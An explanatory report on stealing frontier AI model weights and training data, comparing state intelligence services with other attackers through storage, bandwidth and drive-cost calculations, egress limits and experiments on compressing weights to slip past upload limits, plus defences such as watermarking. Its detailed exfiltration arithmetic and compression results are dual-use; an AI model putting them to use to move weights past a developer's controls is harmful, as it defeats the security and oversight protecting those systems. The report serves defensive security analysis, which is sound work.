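# Stealing AI model weights and petabytes of AI data: state intelligence services compared with anonymous attackers

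## What there is to steal, how large it is, and who might take it

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their models by passing very large collections of text, images and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusting the numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs are useful. By the end, a company has the finished weights, the know-how that went into the training, and a large amount of data and intermediate records. Foreign intelligence services, criminals and commercial rivals all have reasons to want copies of these.

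These assets differ in size by a factor of about a trillion. A useful idea may take a few kilobytes to write down, while a collection of training data can run to several petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, or 10^15 bytes). Size might determine who can steal what, with states taking the large assets and lone hackers the small ones. Testing that hypothesis starts with measuring how large each asset is.

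### Ideas, weights and bulk data

The smallest assets are algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights are scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and the memories of staff, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

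Even a large haul of this kind takes up little storage. A former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China took thousands of pages, including designs for custom hardware, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A page of 500 words takes about three kilobytes as plain text, so ten thousand pages would take about 30 megabytes. Diagrams and formatting would multiply that figure, but the files would still be easy to carry. Similarly, the research organisation RAND notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a model's architecture, the structure the developer fixes before training begins, can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer", and that many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Access to the right people and documents can therefore set a state apart from other attackers here, but bandwidth and disk space cannot.

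Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. Engineers also call them parameters. The size of a weight file is simply the number of parameters multiplied by the storage that each one takes. For a worked example, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, take a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, a scenario they calibrate roughly to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter:

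1.8 × 10^12 parameters × 2 bytes = 3.6 × 10^12 bytes = 3.6 terabytes

A petabyte would hold about 278 copies of that model (1,000 ÷ 3.6). A single model would need 500 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, to fill a petabyte, so model weights are nowhere near petabyte scale.

The figure of 1.8 trillion is an estimate, but some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so the size of those models is known. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and called it the world's largest open-weight system. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, but the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). According to NVIDIA's model card (2026), Moonshot trained the model in the later stages of training to work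 with weights stored at about four bits each instead of sixteen. Kimi K3 has about one and a half times as many parameters as the GPT-4 example but takes up less than half the space. So 3.6 terabytes is a reasonable estimate for a large model, though a thief may well find something smaller.

The best unreleased models could be far bigger, but outsiders can only infer their size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates lower bounds for 21 closed models, including about 110 billion parameters for OpenAI's flagships and 405 billion for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. These bounds don't rule out much larger models, but even a model ten times the size of the GPT-4 example would occupy under 4% of a petabyte.

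The petabytes of data lie outside the finished weights, and a good part of them comes from checkpoints, which are saved states of a model during training. Engineers use checkpoints to resume after a failure or look into a fault. A checkpoint is usually much larger than the finished weights. For a common way of training, *TierCheck* (2026) gives two bytes per parameter for the working weights, plus twelve for a more precise copy of the weights and two sets of running statistics that guide the next adjustment. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or about 25 terabytes for the 1.8-trillion-parameter example.

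One such file is only a fortieth of a petabyte, but training produces many of them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks*, studied 30,000 training jobs over 90 days at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In the five representative jobs they describe, a checkpoint took up between 1 and 10 terabytes. For a large text model at the upper end of that range, the system saved a checkpoint roughly every 28 minutes, or every 200 steps at a little over eight seconds each. If ByteDance kept them all, that job would fill a petabyte in two to four days.

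Diagnostic records can accumulate even faster. ByteDance's engineers sometimes save the model's raw predictions at every step, which take up 30 to 300 megabytes per chip. At the lowest rate, a cluster of 4,000 chips, which is at the small end of those in the study, produces 120 gigabytes per step and a petabyte in about 8,300 steps. Engineers often turn this logging off once a run is stable because it produces so much data.

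Training data varies the most in size. The text collection for one large ByteDance model was about 20 terabytes, less than one full checkpoint of the GPT-4 example. The collection for a multimodal model, which also learns from images and video, was about 6 petabytes in more than three million files. Petabytes of stolen training data would therefore be mostly images and video. Much of this material may be worth less to a thief than its size suggests because, as RAND observes, developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from suppliers who can sell it again.

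The best public figure for the storage behind a whole training run comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips, served by a storage system with a capacity of 240 petabytes across 7,500 servers. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take 0.81 terabytes, so the system had room for almost 300,000 copies of them.

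Newer figures exist, but none is directly comparable with the earlier ones. Meta (2026) reports operating "hundreds of exabyte-scale storage clusters", an exabyte being 1,000 petabytes, but these also hold the contents of Facebook, Instagram and the company's other services. Among smaller systems, *PRISM* (2026) describes 8 petabytes of storage for about 8,000 chips, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 chips with a little over 2 petabytes. Storage per chip ranges from about 1 terabyte in *PRISM* to about 15 for Llama 3, so the number of chips a company has doesn't show how much data it holds. All of these figures are storage capacities, and the amount of data actually stored may be much smaller.

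How much a thief must copy also depends on whether part of the asset is useful without the rest. A thief who copies a tenth of a document store has a tenth of the documents, and perhaps the best tenth. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model, by contrast, is worth far less than the whole. However, a thief who reaches a checkpoint needs only the working weights, which *TierCheck* counts as one-seventh of the file. Separating them is ordinary engineering. Whenever ByteDance tests a model in mid-training, it discards what is useful only for further training and saves the rest in a standard format.

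### Why weights attract thieves

Much of the writing on AI security concerns weights, even though they are a tiny fraction of what an AI company stores. One reason, according to RAND, is that weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data, because most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file. Weights are also valuable to a thief because they combine everything expensive about a model, namely the computing power, the data and the algorithmic improvements. Estimates put the computing cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND's estimate from that time is under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At that price, the sum that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion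 tokens of output. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's first author, argued that the true saving to a thief is larger, since training costs leave out the talent and infrastructure behind them.

A thief also escapes the developer's control. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who misuse it. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief runs the model on machines the developer can't monitor, and can remove the trained refusals with a modest amount of further training, known as fine-tuning.

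The thief does need chips, and how many depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a few answers from a stolen model could manage with modest hardware. NVIDIA tested Kimi K3 on a system with eight of its GB300 processors, which is costly but far smaller than a data centre. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) reports running a model of about 750 billion parameters, whose files take up some 338 gibibytes (363 gigabytes) of disk, on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. Someone who wants to serve millions of customers with the model, or run thousands of copies as researchers, needs chips on the same scale as the company it was stolen from.

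Age limits the value of stolen weights, because the developer will soon have a better model. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that how much this matters depends on what one fears. In a contest between countries, a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear, although it might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. If the fear is that someone will use the model to do serious harm, the developer having a better one doesn't reduce the danger. Free models also limit the value of stolen weights. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so a thief who steals a closed model gains only its advantage over the best open one. When that advantage is a dangerous ability that no open model has, it is the reason to steal the model.

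### State actors and anonymous attackers

A state actor is an intelligence service or military unit, or a group working under its direction. The definition includes such groups because a government can act through a contractor it hires or a criminal gang it steers. An anonymous attacker is one whose identity is not publicly known. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack.

Treating "state actor" and "anonymous attacker" as opposites causes a good deal of confusion, because an attacker can be both. "State actor" describes who someone is and suggests what they can spend, while "anonymous" means only that observers don't know who the attacker is. An unidentified attacker may be a teenager, a ransom gang, a disgruntled employee or a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence services train to stay hidden, and one that wants to mislead investigators can pose as a criminal.

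The SolarWinds intrusion, which Nevo describes to Rodriguez and Harris, shows how long a state attacker can go unidentified. From 2019, the attackers used software updates from the supplier SolarWinds to plant backdoors in 18,000 organisations, then chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, for closer attention. Nevo says the attackers were probably a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. They were inside for an estimated 14 months before anyone detected them.

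States also use people who look like ordinary employees. *AI Security Priorities* lists recruiting insiders, who have authorised access and steal data or help a thief, and deceptive remote hiring, in which applicants get IT jobs under stolen identities, sometimes with AI-generated photographs. If a remote engineer copies files and vanishes, the company may not be able to tell at first whether the engineer was a spy or a petty thief.

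Some thefts by unidentified attackers may be the work of states, so a list of those thefts doesn't establish what small groups can do. It is more useful to compare attackers that have a state's money, staff, legal powers and patience with attackers that don't, regardless of how they are labelled. RAND takes this approach when it grades attacking operations on a five-step scale of resources and capability.

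### The stages of a theft

Moving stolen data out of the victim's systems is called exfiltration, and the size of an asset matters most directly at this stage. Egress is the flow of data out of a server, network or data centre, and an egress limit caps how much can leave in a given time. The limit has to apply to data leaving the company, because large transfers inside it are routine. When ByteDance tests one of its large multimodal models in mid-training, the test cluster fetches about 2.6 terabytes from another data centre, and Chen and colleagues counted 3,589 tests across 19 training jobs in 30 days. If a defender raised an alarm at every multi-terabyte transfer, most alarms would be for routine transfers like these. A transfer of the same size to an unknown address outside the company would be more suspicious.

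Exfiltration is only one part of the work. A complete theft has five stages:

1. Get in: gain a foothold in the company's network or premises, or the help of an insider.
2. Find the asset: reach the machines that hold it and get past encryption and access controls.
3. Move it out: carry the data past the company's boundary, over a network or on a physical device.
4. Store it: keep a complete and usable copy somewhere the victim cannot reach.
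5. Make use of it: run the model, train on the data, apply the ideas or sell them.

The thief also has to avoid notice, at least until the third stage is over, and a slow transfer gives the defender more days to spot it. An insider may begin at the second stage or even the third. Someone who steals an algorithmic insight by listening to a conversation passes through the middle three stages almost at once, while someone who wants 6 petabytes of video has serious trouble moving and storing it. Model weights, at a few terabytes, fall between the two. The open question is at which of the five stages a state's resources give it something a smaller attacker cannot get another way.

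## Calculations: the bandwidth and storage a theft needs

Anyone can estimate two of those stages, moving the data out and storing it. The size of the asset and the speed of the connection determine how long the transfer takes, and the size and the price of disks determine how much storage costs. If size is what keeps small attackers away from an AI company's data, the transfer time or the storage cost should be too high for them.

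### Transfer times

The time a transfer takes is the size of the data divided by the rate at which it moves:

time = size ÷ rate

Network providers quote speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the first step is to multiply the size by eight. Take the 3.6 terabytes of weights in the GPT-4 example and a connection of 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second, which many households can now buy:

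3.6 × 10^12 bytes × 8 = 2.88 × 10^13 bits

2.88 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 28,800 seconds = 8 hours

The table repeats the calculation for other assets and speeds. Connections of 100 gigabits per second are common in data centres but rare elsewhere.

| Asset | Size | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
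| Kimi K3 weights | 1.56 terabytes | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weights in the GPT-4 example | 3.6 terabytes | 3.3 days | 8 hours | 48 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One full checkpoint of that model | 25 terabytes | 23 days | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| One petabyte | 1,000 terabytes | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| ByteDance's multimodal training data | 6 petabytes | 15 years | 1.5 years | 56 days | 5.6 days |

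These are minimum times, which assume that the thief has the whole connection and that nothing interrupts the transfer. The slowest link on the route limits the speed of the whole transfer. If the victim's network can send only 1 gigabit per second, an intelligence service with a 100-gigabit line waits eight hours for the weights, as long as a hobbyist would.

A thief who can wait needs much less bandwidth. Stealing 3.6 terabytes over the 14 months that the SolarWinds attackers went undetected would mean copying about 8.5 gigabytes a day, roughly the data in four hours of high-definition video, at an average of 0.8 megabits per second. Stealing a petabyte over the same period would mean copying 2.3 terabytes a day, or about 217 megabits per second without a break.

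RAND counts the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, because it makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent". That is true of a thief in a hurry, but less so of one who can spread the transfer over a year, and compressing the weights would shrink the daily amount further. RAND's point is much stronger for petabytes of data. A company that let no more than 100 megabits per second out to unfamiliar addresses could lose the weights in just over three days, but it would lose less than half a petabyte in 14 months.

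### Buying or renting the storage

Storing a set of weights costs very little. A 4-terabyte hard drive, enough for the GPT-4 example, sold for about $240 on average in September 2026, according to Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*. A thief could also rent space from the storage company Backblaze, which has charged $6.95 per terabyte a month since May 2026, or about $25 a month for 3.6 terabytes.

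A petabyte fits on 34 hard drives of 30 terabytes each (1,000 ÷ 30 = 33.3). Such a drive cost $1,216 in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, so the set would cost about $41,300. Consumer drives could be cheaper. *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar, 2026), a hobbyist's record of eight years of purchases, lists a 20-terabyte external drive on sale for $549.99 in late November. Fifty of those would hold a petabyte for about $27,500. Renting the same space from Backblaze would cost $6,950 a month, so buying is cheaper if the data will be kept for more than about half a year. Rented storage also leaves the data with a supplier that can close the account or give records to the police.

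Solid-state drives, which have no moving parts, are much faster than hard drives but cost far more. Tom's Hardware reports a price of $22,600 for a 30-terabyte model, so a petabyte would cost about $768,000. A thief who only wants to keep the data doesn't need solid-state drives.

All of these prices have risen steeply, largely because AI data centres are buying so many drives. The external drive Kretzschmar found for $549.99 cost $249.99 two years earlier, when a petabyte of them would have cost $12,500. The 30-terabyte drive went from $495 to $1,216 in a year. Small buyers also have trouble finding stock. Seagate and Western Digital, two of the three large manufacturers, have told investors that their production of high-capacity drives for data centres is sold out through 2027, and buyers without a long-term contract pay the market price. Three of the four second-hand models Kretzschmar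 looked up were sold out. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage* reports that even the Internet Archive and Wikimedia are struggling to find drives or paying extremely high prices for them.

A ransom gang could easily pay $27,500 to $41,300, which is about the price of a new car, and a few people with ordinary salaries could manage it between them. They would also need machines to plug the drives into, and they would want spare drives or a second copy because some disks in any large set will fail. Drives for the 6 petabytes of multimodal training data would cost between $165,000 and $243,000, which a successful criminal group could still afford. Storage becomes a real barrier somewhere above that. Matching the 240-petabyte system used for Llama 3 would take 8,000 of the 30-terabyte drives, costing about $9.7 million, and a building with enough power to run them.

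### Carrying the drives by hand

Data can also be carried on hard drives instead of sent over a network. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre because US export controls made such chips hard to get in China. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers and later flew home with the results, several hundred gigabytes that included the model's parameters.

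Accounts of this trip differ on how much data the suitcases held. Huang and Lin write that the drives contained 80 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took this to mean 80 terabytes on each of 60 drives, or 4.8 petabytes in total. The smaller figure is almost certainly right. Split across 60 drives, 80 terabytes is about 1.3 terabytes each, an ordinary size for a portable drive. The large hard drives on sale in 2026 hold 20 or 30 terabytes, so 80 terabytes per drive is hard to believe.

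The trip therefore moved less than a tenth of a petabyte. The same method could carry far more, because 60 drives of 30 terabytes each would have held 1.8 petabytes. If the journey took 24 hours from door to door, the engineers moved their 80 terabytes at an average of 7.4 gigabits per second. With the larger drives, the rate would have been 167 gigabits per second, faster than any connection in the table above.

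The company chose to fly the 80 terabytes because it expected an internet transfer to take months. At a steady 1 gigabit per second, the transfer would take a little over a week. At 100 megabits per second it would take 74 days, so the company may have expected a speed closer to that. Connections between countries can evidently be much slower than the equipment at either end allows.

The engineers were carrying their own employer's data, and it is unclear whether the arrangement broke any rules. Huang and Lin note that violations are hard to establish because layers of intermediaries usually separate the Chinese users of such chips from the American companies that make them. The Malaysian government was still checking the account when Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) appeared. The engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, having packed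 them all in one piece of luggage a year earlier.

A thief doing the same would first have to fill the drives at the victim's premises. Large hard drives write at roughly 250 megabytes per second. At that speed, copying 3.6 terabytes takes four hours and filling a 30-terabyte drive takes 33 hours. Filling 34 of them one after another would take 47 days. Filling them all at once would take 33 hours, but someone would have to connect 34 drives to the company's machines without raising suspicion.

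Carrying drives out avoids any limit on outgoing network traffic, but it requires an insider with time and the right permissions. A state may be better at recruiting that person or placing them in the job, though the disks cost every attacker the same. A limit on outgoing traffic therefore protects little if staff can attach their own drives to machines that hold the weights.

### What large states have built

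Intelligence services handle far larger flows of data than any of these. Most of the public detail is more than a decade old. It comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, and from the inquiries and official statements that followed. Many of the documents concern GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart.

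The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) published the specification of one transatlantic cable. The cable carried 47 channels, called bearers, each at 10 gigabits per second. At full capacity it could carry 470 gigabits per second, or about 5 petabytes a day, so a petabyte would take under five hours. About 100,000 bearers made up the core of the internet at the time, and GCHQ could in principle reach a small percentage of them.

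GCHQ had much of this access because of the United Kingdom's location. The Intercept (2015) reported from the leaked documents that GCHQ estimated in 2010 that a quarter of all internet traffic crossed the country, through some 1,600 cables. By September 2012, its Tempora system was collecting more than 40 billion pieces of content a day, including emails, instant messages and voice calls, which analysts could search with a tool much like Google. GCHQ was also storing about 50 billion metadata records a day, which show who contacted whom and when, but not what they wrote or said. It planned to double that number by the end of the year.

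No criminal group could build such a system, however much it spent on disks, because it could not get taps onto the cables. The Intelligence and Security Committee found that, at any one time, even GCHQ drew on only a fraction of the bearers available to it, because it lacked the equipment, analysts and money to process more. Its computers compared the traffic with lists of targets and discarded most of it. Analysts never looked at the vast majority of what one of the two main systems kept, although all of it related to known targets. GCHQ typically kept the content of communications for only three to 30 days, and metadata for 30 days to six months.

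The NSA's own figures show the same narrowing. According to Dark Reading's *NSA*, the agency stated in 2013 that the internet carried 1,826 petabytes a day and that the NSA "touches" 1.6% of this, or about 29 petabytes. It selected 0.025% of that amount for review, about 7 terabytes, which is roughly the size of two copies of the weights in the GPT-4 example.

The NSA also built a large data centre in Utah in the early 2010s. Its capacity is classified, and outside estimates have differed by orders of magnitude, so it is poor evidence for how much a state can store. China's intelligence services have published nothing comparable to the British and American figures. They could probably do at least as much today as GCHQ did in 2012, but that is an inference from the country's data centre industry.

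### How much this capacity helps a thief

Storage and bandwidth mostly don't separate states from other attackers when the target is model weights. The thief needs a $240 disk and a household internet connection. The theft is limited by the victim's outgoing connection and the chance that someone notices. A state can buy a faster line and a bigger data centre, but these don't get the data out of the victim's network any sooner or make the transfer less conspicuous.

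An intelligence service with access to cables could get round both limits when a company moves a model between its own sites. According to the Snowden documents, GCHQ and the NSA tapped the links between Yahoo's data centres and those between Google's. AI companies send models over similar links, as ByteDance does when it tests a model in mid-training. A service that copied such a transfer would get the weights without causing any outgoing traffic for the company to detect. Encrypting the link prevents this unless the service also has the keys. A company that encrypts everything between its sites therefore removes most of the advantage a cable tap would give a state, but it still has to guard the keys, which are very small files.

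States have used their collection systems to get at small files too. The Intercept describes a GCHQ system that searched cookies, the data that websites leave on a visitor's computer. In one six-month period it could search more than 18 billion records from cookies and similar identifiers. GCHQ used the system to identify employees of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and later broke into the company's network and stole encryption keys that protect mobile phone calls. GCHQ also used it to find the online accounts of three engineers at Belgacom, a Belgian telecommunications company, and then infected their computers.

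In both cases, GCHQ used the massive store of data to help choose whom to attack, which is part of the first stage of a theft. A state could find an AI company's engineers in the same way. If a state's bandwidth and storage give it an advantage in stealing weights, that advantage most plausibly lies in choosing targets, and limits on outgoing traffic do nothing to reduce it.

Size is a bigger obstacle when the theft involves petabytes of data. Moving a petabyte in nine days takes a steady 10 gigabits per second, which a small group could arrange at its own end by renting servers. Nearly all victims would notice that much traffic going to an unknown recipient, though a company that routinely sends out large volumes of data might not. The drives are affordable, as shown above, but the difficulty grows once the data has arrived.

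A stolen petabyte of video at 5 megabits per second, a common rate for high definition, would contain about 444,000 hours of footage, or 51 years. A hundred people watching eight hours a day would need about 556 working days to get through it. In practice a thief would search by computer, which requires software, processors and people who know what they are looking for. Intelligence services have all of these, but GCHQ's experience suggests that they still run short of them.

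Training a model on the data costs even more than storing it. VDURA, a company that sells storage systems, priced a 25-petabyte system that could feed about 2,000 AI chips at 1,000 gigabytes per second. Over three years it would cost $12.86 million ($0.5 million per petabyte) with a mixture of hard drives and solid-state drives, and $51.6 million ($2.1 million per petabyte) with solid-state drives alone. Neither price includes the chips. VDURA sells the cheaper kind of system, so it has a reason to make the alternative look expensive, but even the cheaper one costs at least 12 times as much per petabyte as the bare hard drives.

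A thief willing to accept slower storage could spend less. VDURA's system would read a petabyte in about 17 minutes, while 34 hard drives reading in parallel at 250 megabytes per second each would take 33 hours. The slower speed might be enough for a small training run on a few chips. The expensive system is for someone who wants to train a large model without leaving thousands of chips idle while they wait for data.

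Some companies could also store and use this much stolen data. ByteDance and Meta already run storage on this scale, and a rival AI company would probably have more use for 6 petabytes of training video than an intelligence service would. Exploiting a very large haul requires data centres, which a state has partly because it can call on its country's companies.

A gang that wants a ransom can threaten to publish the stolen data without ever using it, and has to show the victim only enough to make the threat credible. It also has less to steal, since a few terabytes of internal documents may harm a company more than a petabyte of video. A state that wants to study everything a company has gathered needs a full copy and the means to search it, so petabyte-scale theft is a more serious concern when the likely thief is a state or a large competitor.

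## Experiments: shrinking a model and limiting what leaves the building

A company can slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data can leave its network, but a thief can compress the file so that it takes less time to send. Researchers have tested both methods, though only on models much smaller than the ones most worth stealing.

### Why an egress limit is hard to get round

An egress limit works even against an undetected attacker. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, start from the observation that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything. Many other defences have to recognise or block a particular method of attack, so an attacker with a zero-day (a software flaw that the maker has not yet discovered or fixed) may get past them. The limit holds even if the attacker controls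 every server behind it, as long as they don't also control the device that enforces it.

For that reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for hardware to enforce the limit, as RAND does. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. The draft standard puts the weights in isolated enclaves whose outgoing connections physically cannot exceed a set rate. Anything too large for the connection, such as a model being moved to another site, would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

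Anthropic already uses a gentler version. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its weights, which let it block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. In the full report, Anthropic called the controls experimental and a step towards networks with no outside connection, should those become necessary. Setting them up also forced the company to work out where its data was going. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), egress limits were still among the ten weight-security controls the company listed this summer. The public version removes caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how tight the limits are.

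A company cannot set the limit lower than the amount of data its customers need. The defence therefore works best when the model is large compared with what it sends out, a condition the draft standard states. Ryan Greenblatt argued in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, that a company's best model probably meets this condition. He estimated that everything such a model generates over its lifetime would be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights, and perhaps about the same size. If customers used a model much more than that, the company would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Models also take in far more text than they produce, and that input doesn't have to leave the building.

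Greenblatt, who wrote that he was not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building. He gave a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful defence.

Upload limits give small assets almost no protection. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post that accompanies the paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, gives the example of a public model with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises it for one customer. Under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, an intruder could copy out a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours. Encryption keys and algorithmic insights are smaller still. An intruder could also run the model on the company's own machines without taking the weights, which Greenblatt considered less bad than theft but still a serious problem.

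### How compression shortens a slow theft

Brown and colleagues calculated how much compression would help a thief who has to work within an egress limit. Their attacker has already broken into a server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot carry a drive out of the building. The company inspects its outgoing traffic, so the thief can send only a small amount each day without being noticed. In simplified form, the number of days the theft takes is:

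T = M × c ÷ R

M is the size of the weights, c is the fraction that remains after compression, and R is the amount that can leave unnoticed each day. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief on any given day, the thief has to escape detection T times in a row:

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

If 1 gigabyte a day can leave unnoticed, stealing the 3.6 terabytes of the GPT-4 example uncompressed takes 3,600 days, or almost ten years. With the paper's assumed detection rate of 0.1% a day, the theft succeeds about 3% of the time. If the thief can shrink the file to 1/32 of its size, the theft takes about 113 days and succeeds about 89% of the time.

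The table gives the same calculation for several levels of compression and adds a detection rate ten times higher. The top row shows the uncompressed model at 16 bits per parameter.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Days at 1 gigabyte a day | Success at 0.1% detection a day | Success at 1% detection a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,600 gigabytes | 3,600 | 3% | almost zero |
| 4 | 900 gigabytes | 900 | 41% | 0.01% |
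| 3.01 | 677 gigabytes | 677 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1.15 | 259 gigabytes | 259 | 77% | 7% |
| 0.5 (1/32 of the original) | 113 gigabytes | 113 | 89% | 32% |

A company can lose some of the defender's advantage through how it stores its own model. If the company stored the model in the example at four bits per parameter, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3, the thief's chance would rise from 3% to 41%.

The results depend just as heavily on the detection rate, for which there is no good estimate. Brown and colleagues call their rate of 0.1% a day "highly situational". At that rate, an intruder would have a 65% chance of going undetected for 14 months, as the SolarWinds attackers did. At 1% a day, the chance would be 1.4%. We can't tell from SolarWinds which rate is closer to the truth, because it is famous partly for how long it lasted, and intrusions that defenders stop in the first week attract much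 less attention.

The model also uses the same detection rate however much the thief sends each day, a limitation Brown and colleagues acknowledge. If the rate instead rose in proportion to the daily outflow, a thief who sent 2 gigabytes a day would need 1,800 days, face a 0.2% chance of detection each day, and again succeed about 3% of the time. Going slowly would no longer help, because only the total amount sent would matter, but compression would help as much as before.

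Brown and colleagues also leave out of their calculation the computing power and storage that compression uses on the victim's own servers, though they mention both. This omission favours the thief, because the defender might notice the extra load.

### How much of the model survives

The figure of 1/32 is an assumption that goes beyond what the experiments support. It equals half a bit per parameter, while the strongest compression that Brown and colleagues fully tested was 0.58 bits.

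Compression this strong damages a model because it replaces the exact weights with approximations. Engineers who compress a model to cut running costs need it to work immediately, and they usually stop at about a quarter of the original size. A thief can accept a file that works badly at first and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from the Qwen2 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They compressed each model, retrained it and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores about 25%. They also tested AQLM, an existing method designed for running compressed models efficiently.

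| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU with the new method | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | uncompressed | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | uncompressed | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | about 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, about one-fourteenth of its original size, while compression with AQLM had reduced it to guessing. Retraining took a billion tokens, or about 0.01% of the text Alibaba had used to train the model. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

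However, MMLU probably understates the damage. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text. Its loss, which rises as predictions get worse, went from 3.28 to 3.69 at 1.15 bits, so the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

The 7-billion-parameter model fared worse. At 3.01 bits it lost five points, and the new method did no better than AQLM. At about 1.5 bits it lost roughly half its margin over guessing. But it was retrained on only 50 million tokens instead of a billion, so comparing the two models doesn't show whether size makes compression easier or harder.

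Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They compressed Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.1 bits per parameter with almost no increase in the average error of the weights. If the same compression worked on the GPT-4 example, the file would shrink to 22.5 gigabytes, which an attacker could send out in 23 days at a gigabyte a day. But they ran no full evaluation of the compressed Llama model, and a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model still works. The paper's claim of up to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" therefore goes well beyond what its test scores support. The best-supported figure is the 14-fold compression of the smaller Qwen2 model.

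Nobody tested a frontier model. The GPT-4 example has more than 250 times as many parameters as the larger Qwen2 model. A thief in 2026 would also want a model that can carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws. MMLU doesn't measure that ability, and small errors could add up over a long task. Even a modest loss of ability could wipe out the stolen model's lead over free ones.

### Changing or marking the weights

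Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights. One was to train a model so that its weights are harder to compress. After 100 million tokens of this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 3 to 10% harder to compress, though the results were noisy. If the compressed file in the example grew by that much, the theft would take 116 to 124 days instead of 113.

Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without affecting the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could partly undo this by converting the pieces to a standard form. They got a single layer working again with tens of steps of retraining, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder. Adding random noise to the weights made the conversion considerably less accurate but lowered the model's MMLU score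 by 6%. Brown and colleagues also expected a sophisticated attacker to filter the noise out.

The most promising of the three was forensic watermarking, which hides a signature in the weights. Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit signature, which could record when the company made a copy and which data centre or server it was for. If the copy later turned up elsewhere, the company could tell where and when it had leaked. Adding the signature to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and they could still read it without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens.

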